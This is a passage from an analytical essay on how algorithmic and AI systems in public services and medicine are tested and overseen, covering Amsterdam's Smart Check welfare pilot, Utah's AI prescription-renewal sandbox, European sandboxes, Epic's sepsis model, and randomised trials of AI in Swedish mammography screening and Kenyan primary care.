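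These replies show that a live trial without individual consent could sometimes be acceptable, but not that this one was necessary. Staff could have first tested the corrected model silently on new applications. That would probably have revealed both the excess flags and the unstable bias without exposing anyone to an investigation. The city needed a live pilot only to learn how staff responded to the model, and it had no reason to study that until the model was good enough to use.

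No test result could have answered De Zwart's main objection. He doubts that a government may legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. Amnesty International takes a similar position. Van Trigt (2026) reports in *Amnesty International* that the organisation wants a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms, and wants public bodies to stop using them even before a ban. Someone who holds this view would still object if Smart Check turned out to be accurate.

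De Zwart suggested that the city could instead look for people who are entitled to welfare but do not claim it. An error would then usually mean an unwanted offer of help, which is much less harmful than an investigation. But an algorithm meant to help people can still put them at risk. The national benefits office uses an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, and offers them a personal adviser. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted, most of them found by the algorithm, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). In 2025 the Court of Audit found that staff who look for misuse could read the advisers' notes. The office was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not put it in the public register.

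### Back to the caseworkers

After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, even though it had analysed their decisions and found bias against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision", because the old process had many of the faults that people feared in the new one. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why the city held the model to a higher standard than its staff.

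Chen's question has some good answers. A single model applies the same error to every applicant, while caseworkers differ and can explain themselves or listen to an objection. Henk Kroon, who helps people with welfare claims, feared that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls". The city also understood its caseworkers' bias better than the model's, which had changed direction between two tests. These are reasons to be cautious about replacing caseworkers with a model, but they don't justify leaving the caseworkers' errors uncorrected.

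Van der Vliet's group had always said the old process was discriminatory. Similar complaints have continued elsewhere in the Dutch benefits system. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis at the national benefits agency UWV, whose fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had had the analysis since the previous December. In Amsterdam, however, caseworkers' errors had fallen more heavily on Dutch nationals, so it isn't safe to assume which group a human process will disadvantage.

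The city has promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times. A 2024 draft of the City of Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, a letter to the council, lists some existing safeguards. A second person checks every decision on an application, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city does not ask about religion or origin. The draft omits the analysis from the Smart Check pilot and has only a note to consider adding a reference to it.

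The draft also counts complaints about how staff treated people. There were 116 in 2023. Only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their descriptions. Complaint counts are a very poor proxy for bias, because an applicant who faces an unnecessary investigation cannot see whether other people with similar papers avoided one. The city found its caseworkers' bias only by comparing groups, and it could keep doing so without an algorithm. Each year it could re-examine a random sample of applications, including ones that caseworkers had passed, and publish the false positive share for each group.

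## Utah's AI prescription renewals and the regulatory sandbox

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through Doctronic's AI chatbot. They pay $4 and, unlike Amsterdam's welfare applicants, can decline to use the system or ask for a human doctor instead. The state suspended some licensing rules for the trial, on condition that physicians checked the AI's early decisions. Those physicians agreed with most of its recommendations, and the state knew of no serious injuries when it published its first update. But the trial has handled too few renewals to rule out rare, serious errors, and the state has little evidence so far that patients are better off.

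### How the sandbox works

American law normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe medicines, so Doctronic needed an exemption. Utah Code's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* (2026) allows the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state legislature created in 2024, to relax state rules for a company temporarily if the relevant agencies agree. For Doctronic, the relevant agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses Utah's doctors.

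The sandbox's main purpose is to gather evidence about the rules, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A rule that requires a doctor's approval may protect patients or only make them wait, and a trial can help the legislature decide whether to keep it. An agreement initially lasts up to 12 months and doesn't mean the state endorses the product.

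The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The division agreed not to enforce its licensing rules against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions with AI, or against physicians who are named on those prescriptions but never deal with the patient. It also waived the usual requirement that the AI keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Other laws still apply, and patients keep their right to sue.

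To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the details against Surescripts, a network of prescription records, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests the patient should have had. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system recommends another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. If they don't fit or they conflict, it must pass the request to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

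The agreement covers about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioids, and Doctronic also left out injections. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

The agreement set out three phases of review:

| Phase | What physicians review | When they review it |
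|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal for the first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

The state later extended the first phase. The drugs fall into nine groups, such as cardiovascular and eye medicines, and each group must now reach 250 prescriptions before the office will consider moving it to phase two. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that not every group had reached that number.

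The agreement lists benchmarks, including how often the AI approves a request and how often physicians agree with it, but sets no pass mark for either and names no result that would stop the pilot. A higher approval rate could be a bad sign if the extra approvals were unsafe. Doctronic must send the office monthly figures and report any harm it learns of. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. Either side can also end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

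The office therefore has ample power to stop the pilot but has not committed to doing so under any specific conditions. Amsterdam made nearly the opposite mistake by requiring certainty that its model did not discriminate.

### The first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both describe. For every 100 requests, the results were roughly these:

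- The AI recommended renewal in 72 cases. The first physician agreed in 66 of them (91%) and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other six.
- A second physician looked at those six and thought renewal was appropriate in four. At least one physician had then approved 70 of the 72 (97%).
- The AI escalated the remaining 28 cases to a physician, who thought it was right to do so in 19 (69%) and overcautious in nine.

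Neither article gives the number of cases behind the percentages. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives the best indication of scale, in its summary of an investigation published by the Utah broadcaster KUER. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 cases, two physicians both disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. If all 13 were among the completed requests, they make up at least 2% of those requests, close to the 3% in the earlier results.

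The reviewing physicians worked with Doctronic, which had an interest in the outcome. They were also checking recommendations the AI had already made, and a busy doctor may find it easier to agree than to object. Still, they questioned almost a tenth of the AI's recommendations.

Doctronic has publicly described the results as 97% agreement with human doctors. That is generous, because it counts a case as agreement if either physician approved it. The second physician saw only cases that the first had questioned, and so could raise the score but never lower it. If a second physician had also checked the cases that the first approved, and had questioned 9% of them, both would have approved only about 83% of the AI's recommendations:

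0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 0.83

The 91% figure is fairer, but it is only a proxy for what happened to patients. Two doctors can agree on a renewal that harms someone, especially if neither has seen the blood test that would have shown the risk. A doctor who asks for more information may be too cautious, so some of the disagreements were probably not errors by the AI.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about renewals as often as they agreed with each other. The rate of agreement between reviewers would be a good benchmark if two physicians had independently judged the same random sample of requests without knowing what the AI had recommended. Second opinions on disputed cases cannot provide that benchmark.

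The state has much less information about benefits. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no "robust evidence" of benefits, because most measurements of them were due in later phases. The office had heard that people liked being able to use the service at night and in several languages, and that some pharmacists found it convenient.

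The potential benefit is large. The state and Doctronic both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, one of the company's two chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that difficulty in getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. But some of Doctronic's users would have renewed their prescriptions anyway. They saved time, but may have missed a conversation in which their own doctor would have noticed something wrong. The state could use pharmacy records to check whether Doctronic's users go without their medicines less often than similar patients who renew in the usual way.

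### What a few hundred renewals can show

The state's update after three months recorded no serious safety incidents. In a small pilot, that is compatible with a fairly high risk. If each renewal has a probability *p* of causing a serious event, the chance that *n* renewals cause none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the upper limit for *p* to be the value at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

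(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, 250 renewals with no serious events put the upper limit on the serious event rate at 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would cause about 120 serious events. The true rate is probably far lower, since patients have already been taking these drugs, but 250 renewals are not enough to establish that. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 renewals without a serious event.

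The rule is also reliable only if someone notices every event and every renewal carries the same risk, and both conditions are doubtful here. A patient who falls ill two months after a renewal may not connect the two, or may tell their own doctor instead of Doctronic. The drug groups mix easy cases with harder ones. The cardiovascular group contains statins, which many people take for high cholesterol, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug that requires blood tests. The group could reach 250 prescriptions with hardly any for sacubitril-valsartan.

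Phase one has a more basic weakness as a test of how safe the AI would be unsupervised. A physician approves each renewal before the pharmacy receives it, so a clean record reflects the work of both the AI and the physician, who may have stopped the renewals that would have done harm. The 13 cases in which both physicians disagreed with the AI are better evidence of what it might do on its own, though some of them might have been harmless.

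Once physicians review only a sample, they are much less likely to see a rare error. The table gives the chance that they see at least one in 1,000 renewals, if they recognise every error they look at:

| How often the error occurs | Physicians review all 1,000 | They review 10% | They review 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 renewals | Over 99% | 63% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |

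Physicians need to review about 3,000 renewals to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000. If they review 10% of renewals, Doctronic would have to process about 30,000 to reach that number. At the rate it received requests up to September, that would take almost ten years, even if the AI approved every request.

Fierce Healthcare reports that 10% sampling will start in phase two, but under the agreement it starts in phase three. The difference matters because phase two is the only phase in which a physician checks everything the AI did after it has acted. Those checks could reveal faults that appear only when the AI sends prescriptions directly to the pharmacy. They come too late to prevent the first mistake, but a physician could still contact a patient who had just collected a 90-day supply.

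Sampling is enough to find common errors, and reviewing every renewal indefinitely would defeat much of the purpose of automation. The state could also make better use of the same number of reviews by checking every renewal of a riskier drug, such as one that prevents blood clots, and very few renewals of hay fever tablets. Pharmacists may catch some errors too, since Doctronic has to tell them which renewals came from an AI.

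### The medical board's demand for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, learned about the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and make sure the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without these checks may stay on an unsuitable treatment for years.

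The state refused the next day. The directors of the AI office and the licensing division replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician still reviewed every renewal. They said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the AI office could cancel the pilot if it became unsafe. They also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting.

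The reply is convincing about the immediate danger, because a physician approved everything in the pilot and suspending it would have prevented few errors. It doesn't explain why the state had not consulted the board beforehand, when doing so would have been easy. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that a five-member board of AI specialists oversaw the programme and that none was a doctor.

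The reply also leaves open whether the reviewing physicians could make the kind of assessment the medical board wanted. Surescripts records show which medicines a patient has collected, but not test results or a doctor's notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found no evidence in the public documents that the system had access to either. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. The AI can ask about blood tests, but patients may not remember the results or know which tests they have missed.

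In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether to make access to medical records a condition of prescription renewal. It decided that Doctronic should encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and should note why any patients declined. It argued that a strict requirement could exclude the people who most needed the service. About 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and many of them presumably have no recent records to share.

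The office also compared the AI with current practice. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve a queue of renewals with little individual review, and Utah's pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill without a doctor's permission. This is an important reply to the board, which had compared the AI with a careful reassessment that many patients do not get. But the memo concedes that records are especially useful in treating long-term illness, which is what most of these drugs are for.

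The memo's claim that the risks are limited is weaker. It states that the drug list leaves out the medicines for which full records matter most, including any that need routine laboratory monitoring. But a few pages later, it proposes that patients have current laboratory results on file before renewing any of three drugs that prevent blood clots, and a recent blood test before renewing chlorthalidone, a diuretic. Nonalgorithmic notes that levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, also needs blood tests.

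The board did not get the suspension it wanted, but criticism from doctors and pharmacists seems to have changed the pilot. The memo cites public comments by members of the medical and pharmacy boards as a reason for stricter rules on riskier drugs. The state removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, which is used for headaches, from the pilot. It also set up a working group with the medical board.

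Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not yet worked out whether a company in Doctronic's position is responsible for its AI's mistakes. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, but its terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months' fees. The office's memo proposed removing these terms for AI renewals. According to Nonalgorithmic, the researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* reported in August that the terms capped damages and required arbitration. The state says patients keep all their legal remedies.

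The state also began an independent review of Doctronic's results. By November it had ten volunteer clinicians working on the review but no official auditor, according to Nonalgorithmic. Outside clinicians have less reason to favour the company, but if they judge only the information the AI collected, they could overlook the same missing test results as Doctronic's physicians.

### Evidence or momentum

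The evidence for starting the pilot was thin. Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care video appointments, in which its AI and human clinicians chose matching treatment plans 99.2% of the time. Both of Doctronic's chief executives co-authored the study. Choosing urgent-care treatment is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug. The state seems to have started the pilot mainly because renewals looked low-risk and physicians would check them all. Those were sensible reasons for a supervised trial, but they would not have justified letting the AI work alone.

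Doctronic could have started even more safely with a silent trial, in which physicians made renewal decisions without seeing the AI's recommendations. This would have shown how often the AI and the physicians differed, but it would not have made renewals any quicker for patients.

The state then resisted pressure to move quickly. Perrone reported in July that Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon, but the pilot was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare described it after seven months. The first phase would originally have covered only 250 patients, but the revised terms require at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine groups, or 2,250 in total. If only renewals completed by the AI count, no more than two groups could have reached 250 by September.

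The 250-prescription threshold measures volume, so a group will eventually reach it however well the AI performs. The office must still approve the move to phase two, and without a pass mark it will have to decide then what counts as good enough. By that point the company, its customers and politicians who support the scheme may be impatient, so a demanding standard would be easier to set in advance.

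Changes to the software are another reason to be careful. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, since physicians had found many of its escalations overcautious. He may well be right that patients are waiting unnecessarily. But physicians would not have reviewed the retuned system's decisions, and it could make errors that the old version avoided. For the first 250 reviews to apply to the software patients were using, the office would have to restart at least part of the count after a major change.

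In October 2026, well before it had established whether Doctronic's service was beneficial, Utah added three more pilots. They cover prescription renewals, first prescriptions for acne and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports that the pilots could eventually provide care and medicines without human review. The state had already approved a Legion Health pilot for mental health prescriptions, and in slides for the medical board it asked for help with about 40 other proposals.

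Momentum seems to explain this expansion better than evidence does. Doctronic's results are for renewals of drugs that a doctor has already chosen, so they cannot show whether Nolla Health's system can diagnose acne. The new pilots are meant to produce evidence, and a cream for mild acne is less dangerous than most drugs. But the state will now have to supervise several companies, each filing monthly reports, before it has finished checking the first company's figures.

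The state used its experience to write stricter terms for Nolla Health. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review, and the state's published answers give the details. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. To move to the next stage, the AI must reach at least 95% agreement with physicians over hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop", such as pregnancy, that should prevent it from prescribing. A severe adverse event returns the system to full physician review. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state announced outside evaluation at the same time.

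Doctronic's agreement with the state lacked conditions like these. Their effect will depend on how the state defines whether physicians agree with the AI. Under a 95% threshold, Doctronic would have failed if only the first physician's opinion counted (91%) and passed if either physician's approval was enough (97%).

Bressman (2026), a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, calls Utah's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*. He would prefer common standards that any medical AI must meet before it practises, much as doctors must complete training and pass examinations. Utah included a similar idea, a supervised "digital residency" for AI, among the long-term options it showed the medical board. Common standards would make it harder for each company to negotiate its own benchmarks, but setting them would still require evidence from supervised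 use.

### Sandboxes in Britain and the European Union

Other sandboxes relax fewer rules than Utah's. Britain's medicines regulator runs the AI Airlock, whose second phase lasted from April 2025 to May 2026. It works with developers of AI medical devices on questions such as what evidence they should provide and how to detect when a device's performance declines after launch. Taking part does not authorize a company to sell its device. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, started a live testing scheme in 2025 for firms that are nearly ready to use an AI system with customers. Its staff advise on the tests, and the firms remain responsible for following the rules. Both schemes probably expose the public to less risk than Utah's does, but they are less able to show whether a rule is necessary because the rule normally stays in force during the test.

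The EU's AI Act (2024) requires every member state to set up a sandbox or share one with other countries. A company that follows its agreed plan in good faith is exempt from fines under the act, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. The authorities can suspend a test if they find a significant risk that nobody can adequately reduce.

The act has separate rules for testing some high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, including systems used in hiring and welfare. The tester needs an approved plan and, in most cases, informed consent from the people involved. It must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The test can run for six months, with a possible six-month extension. Under these rules, Amsterdam would probably have needed welfare applicants' consent to test Smart Check on them.

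## Medical AI: from a field failure to a randomised trial

Hospitals can adopt some kinds of medical AI with much less supervision than Utah required of Doctronic. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using Epic Systems' model for predicting sepsis when an independent study in 2021 found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Researchers have since run randomised trials of other medical AI, including one with about 106,000 women in Sweden and one with nearly 10,000 patients in Kenya. Such trials are the best way to find out whether a tool helps patients, but neither of these two found a statistically significant improvement in its main outcome.

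### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Early treatment can save lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. In 2018 Epic, which supplies software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and could alert staff.

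Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with what happened during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. With an alert at any score of 6 or more, the stays divided like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 |

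The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. Doctors had promptly treated most of the flagged patients who had sepsis without the model's help. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients the model flagged.

A different threshold would have changed these numbers, but the model was also poor at ranking patients by risk. Its AUROC, the measure the Toronto kidney team used, was 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

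In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between the tool's claimed and measured accuracy. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that measure by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, but by then an alert is of little use. The Michigan team excluded scores recorded after a clinician had acted.

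Epic objected that the researchers had defined sepsis differently, had not calibrated the model for their own patients and had ignored two published studies, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. The complaint about calibration is only partly convincing, because rescaling the scores or moving the threshold would have changed the number of alerts but not the AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Epic could more fairly have objected that Michigan was one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the old model with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

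Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had started work in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, so the study probably did not prompt the revision. But the new version addressed some of the same faults. It uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients.

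*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. False alarms remained common. When the researchers set the new version to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Catching 60% required a threshold of 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could get very poor results.

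The new model's scores may be slightly inflated. Staff could see its alerts, and an alert might have led them to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers then used to identify sepsis. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions with alerts hidden from staff, but the hospitals already relied on sepsis alerts. They found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely.

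In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study produced a clear result, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version of the model. Neither study measured whether the alerts changed how many patients died. The old version predicted sepsis badly, at least in Michigan, but we don't know how many patients it harmed, if any.

### Random allocation in Sweden

A hospital could count deaths before and after it switches on an AI system, but any change might be due to a mild winter, new staff or healthier patients. A randomised trial avoids this problem by letting chance decide who gets the system. If the trial is large enough, the two groups will be very similar in age, health and other characteristics, including ones nobody recorded. Any difference in results then comes from the system or from luck.

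*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of such a trial in the Swedish breast screening programme. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, without AI, as is normal practice. In the other, software rated each woman's mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, expected to be about a tenth of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

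Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the hospital's image archive assigned each woman to a group after the radiographer had taken the pictures, so neither the woman nor the radiographer could influence the assignment or knew what it was. The radiologists knew which group they were reading because they could see the AI's ratings. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so the keenest users of AI could not choose to work with it.

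ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the main counts:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 | 262 |
| **Cancers found between screenings** | 82 | 93 |
| **Share of cancers found at screening** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Women wrongly recalled** | 1.5% | 1.4% |

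Screening found a significantly larger share of cancers in the AI group, with essentially no more false alarms. It also took far less of the radiologists' time. Among the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues found that AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

### Cancers found between screenings

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some grow quickly after the screening, but in 20–30% of cases the mammogram already looked highly suspicious. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening, so preventing them is closer to preventing serious illness.

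Finding more cancers at screening doesn't necessarily help anyone. Some grow so slowly that they would never have made the woman ill, and treating them exposes her to surgery or drugs for nothing. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer between screenings. Suppose that AI had found 76 extra harmless cancers and prevented no interval cancers at all. The share found at screening would still have risen from 73.8% to:

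(262 + 76) / (355 + 76) ≈ 78.4%

That is an extreme assumption, because many of the extra cancers might have become dangerous after the two years of follow-up, and finding those early could be very valuable. In the earlier analysis by Lång and colleagues, screening found 19 more invasive cancers in the AI group and 22 more in situ cancers, which had not spread into surrounding tissue and in some cases never would. Some of the extra diagnoses were probably useful and others unnecessary.

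The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a 12% reduction. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 41% of the time. ecancer's article, which came from *The Lancet*, reports the 12% reduction without mentioning that it was not statistically significant.

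The trial did meet its less ambitious main goal, which was to rule out AI causing over 20% more interval cancers, since a small loss might be acceptable in return for so much less work. The upper limit of 18% was just inside that margin. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%, the researchers would have needed more than half a million women in each group.

Gommers and colleagues do not report deaths from breast cancer, which screening aims to prevent. These deaths are rare in any one year and often come long after diagnosis, so interval cancers serve as a proxy. The interval cancers in the AI group included fewer large tumours (38, compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43, compared with 59). These differences are encouraging, but the numbers are small.

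The result may not apply to other screening programmes either. The trial used one AI system and one type of X-ray machine in one region of Sweden, and most of the radiologists were experienced. In the United States, as the cardiologist Eric Topol points out, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading for AI to replace. Pickover's *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases* (2026) describes a British trial which also found that AI could increase detection, but there too it is unclear how many of the extra diagnoses help.

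### Fewer errors in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. In 2025 it introduced AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during each visit. A green light meant no concern, and a yellow light meant a moderate concern. A red alert interrupted the officer, who had to acknowledge it but could then ignore the advice.

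Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits. Without knowing which clinicians had AI, 108 physicians rated the notes from a sample of these visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. About one fewer visit in 18 had a diagnostic error, and about one fewer in 14 had a treatment error.

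These are large improvements, but the physicians saw only the notes. AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write more, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI also paid for the study, helped write it and chose the physicians.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour could also be a misleading guide to the quality of care, since those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for treatment elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

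A second trial was designed to measure what happened to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

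Expert reviewers again preferred the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0%). The trial randomised officers, who see many patients each, and the groups ended up with very different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

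So AI Consult may have helped a little, but the trial could not establish that it did. The researchers had recruited enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failures. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions.

Better decisions may also affect outcomes less than they seem to, since about 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure. Another possible reason is that officers often did not follow the advice. Reviewers judged 92% of the advice in 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. In the 2025 study, the tool had little measurable effect on treatment errors until Penda started coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved. The later trial added no such incentives.

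Two weeks of follow-up may also have been too short to detect some of the tool's benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. If she had sent the child home, the defect might not have caused a crisis within 14 days, in which case the trial would have recorded no failure. One success doesn't show that the tool helps on balance, because cases where its advice was misleading would be much harder for a journalist to find.

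### Ethics rules that someone enforces

Medical researchers have to follow ethics rules that grew out of principles. The Nuremberg Code, for example, declared voluntary consent essential. Researchers now usually need approval from a review board, which can refuse it. Mittelstadt thinks AI principles lack this sort of enforcement.

In the later Kenyan trial, officers and patients gave written consent, and 322 eligible patients declined. An ethics committee approved the plan. A separate safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending or ending the trial. Researchers had to report every death or other serious event to the board within 48 hours. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so without the research rules the tool would have had much less outside supervision.

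The Swedish researchers followed looser rules on consent. The ethics authority waived written consent, and women invited to screening could opt out of the trial. That seems reasonable for a change in how radiologists read an X-ray, but women who didn't read the invitation carefully may have taken part without realising it.

The researchers also set a safety limit in advance, which Amsterdam and Utah did not do. The trial would continue only if AI-supported screening found more than three cancers per 1,000 women among the first 80,000 participants. It found 6.1, but ordinary screening found 5.1, so AI-supported screening could have found 40% fewer cancers than ordinary screening and still passed. The check also came after most of the women in the trial had been screened.

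Review boards also have to consider the patients who are treated without the AI. In the 2025 Kenyan study, AI Consult ran in the background for the comparison group, but clinicians could not see its alerts. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain, died after a visit in which the tool had raised several red alerts. An infant in the AI group also died, early in the study when red alerts did not reliably appear on screen. The researchers judged that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths. Withholding the alerts was reasonable only while nobody knew whether they did more good than harm overall. A safety board can end a trial once that is known, although the later Kenyan trial had no formal rule for stopping early if the tool proved beneficial.

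The rules apply only to research, which leaves a large gap. A hospital would have needed a research ethics board's approval to randomise patients to Epic's model, but not normally to switch it on as part of ordinary care. This can make careful testing more trouble than using an untested tool on everyone.

### Results for software that has changed

The Swedish trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. It tested version 1.7.0 of the AI system, and a hospital buying the system now may get a different version. A newer version is probably better, but even a small technical difference can matter. The Toronto kidney model failed because of a change in image format.

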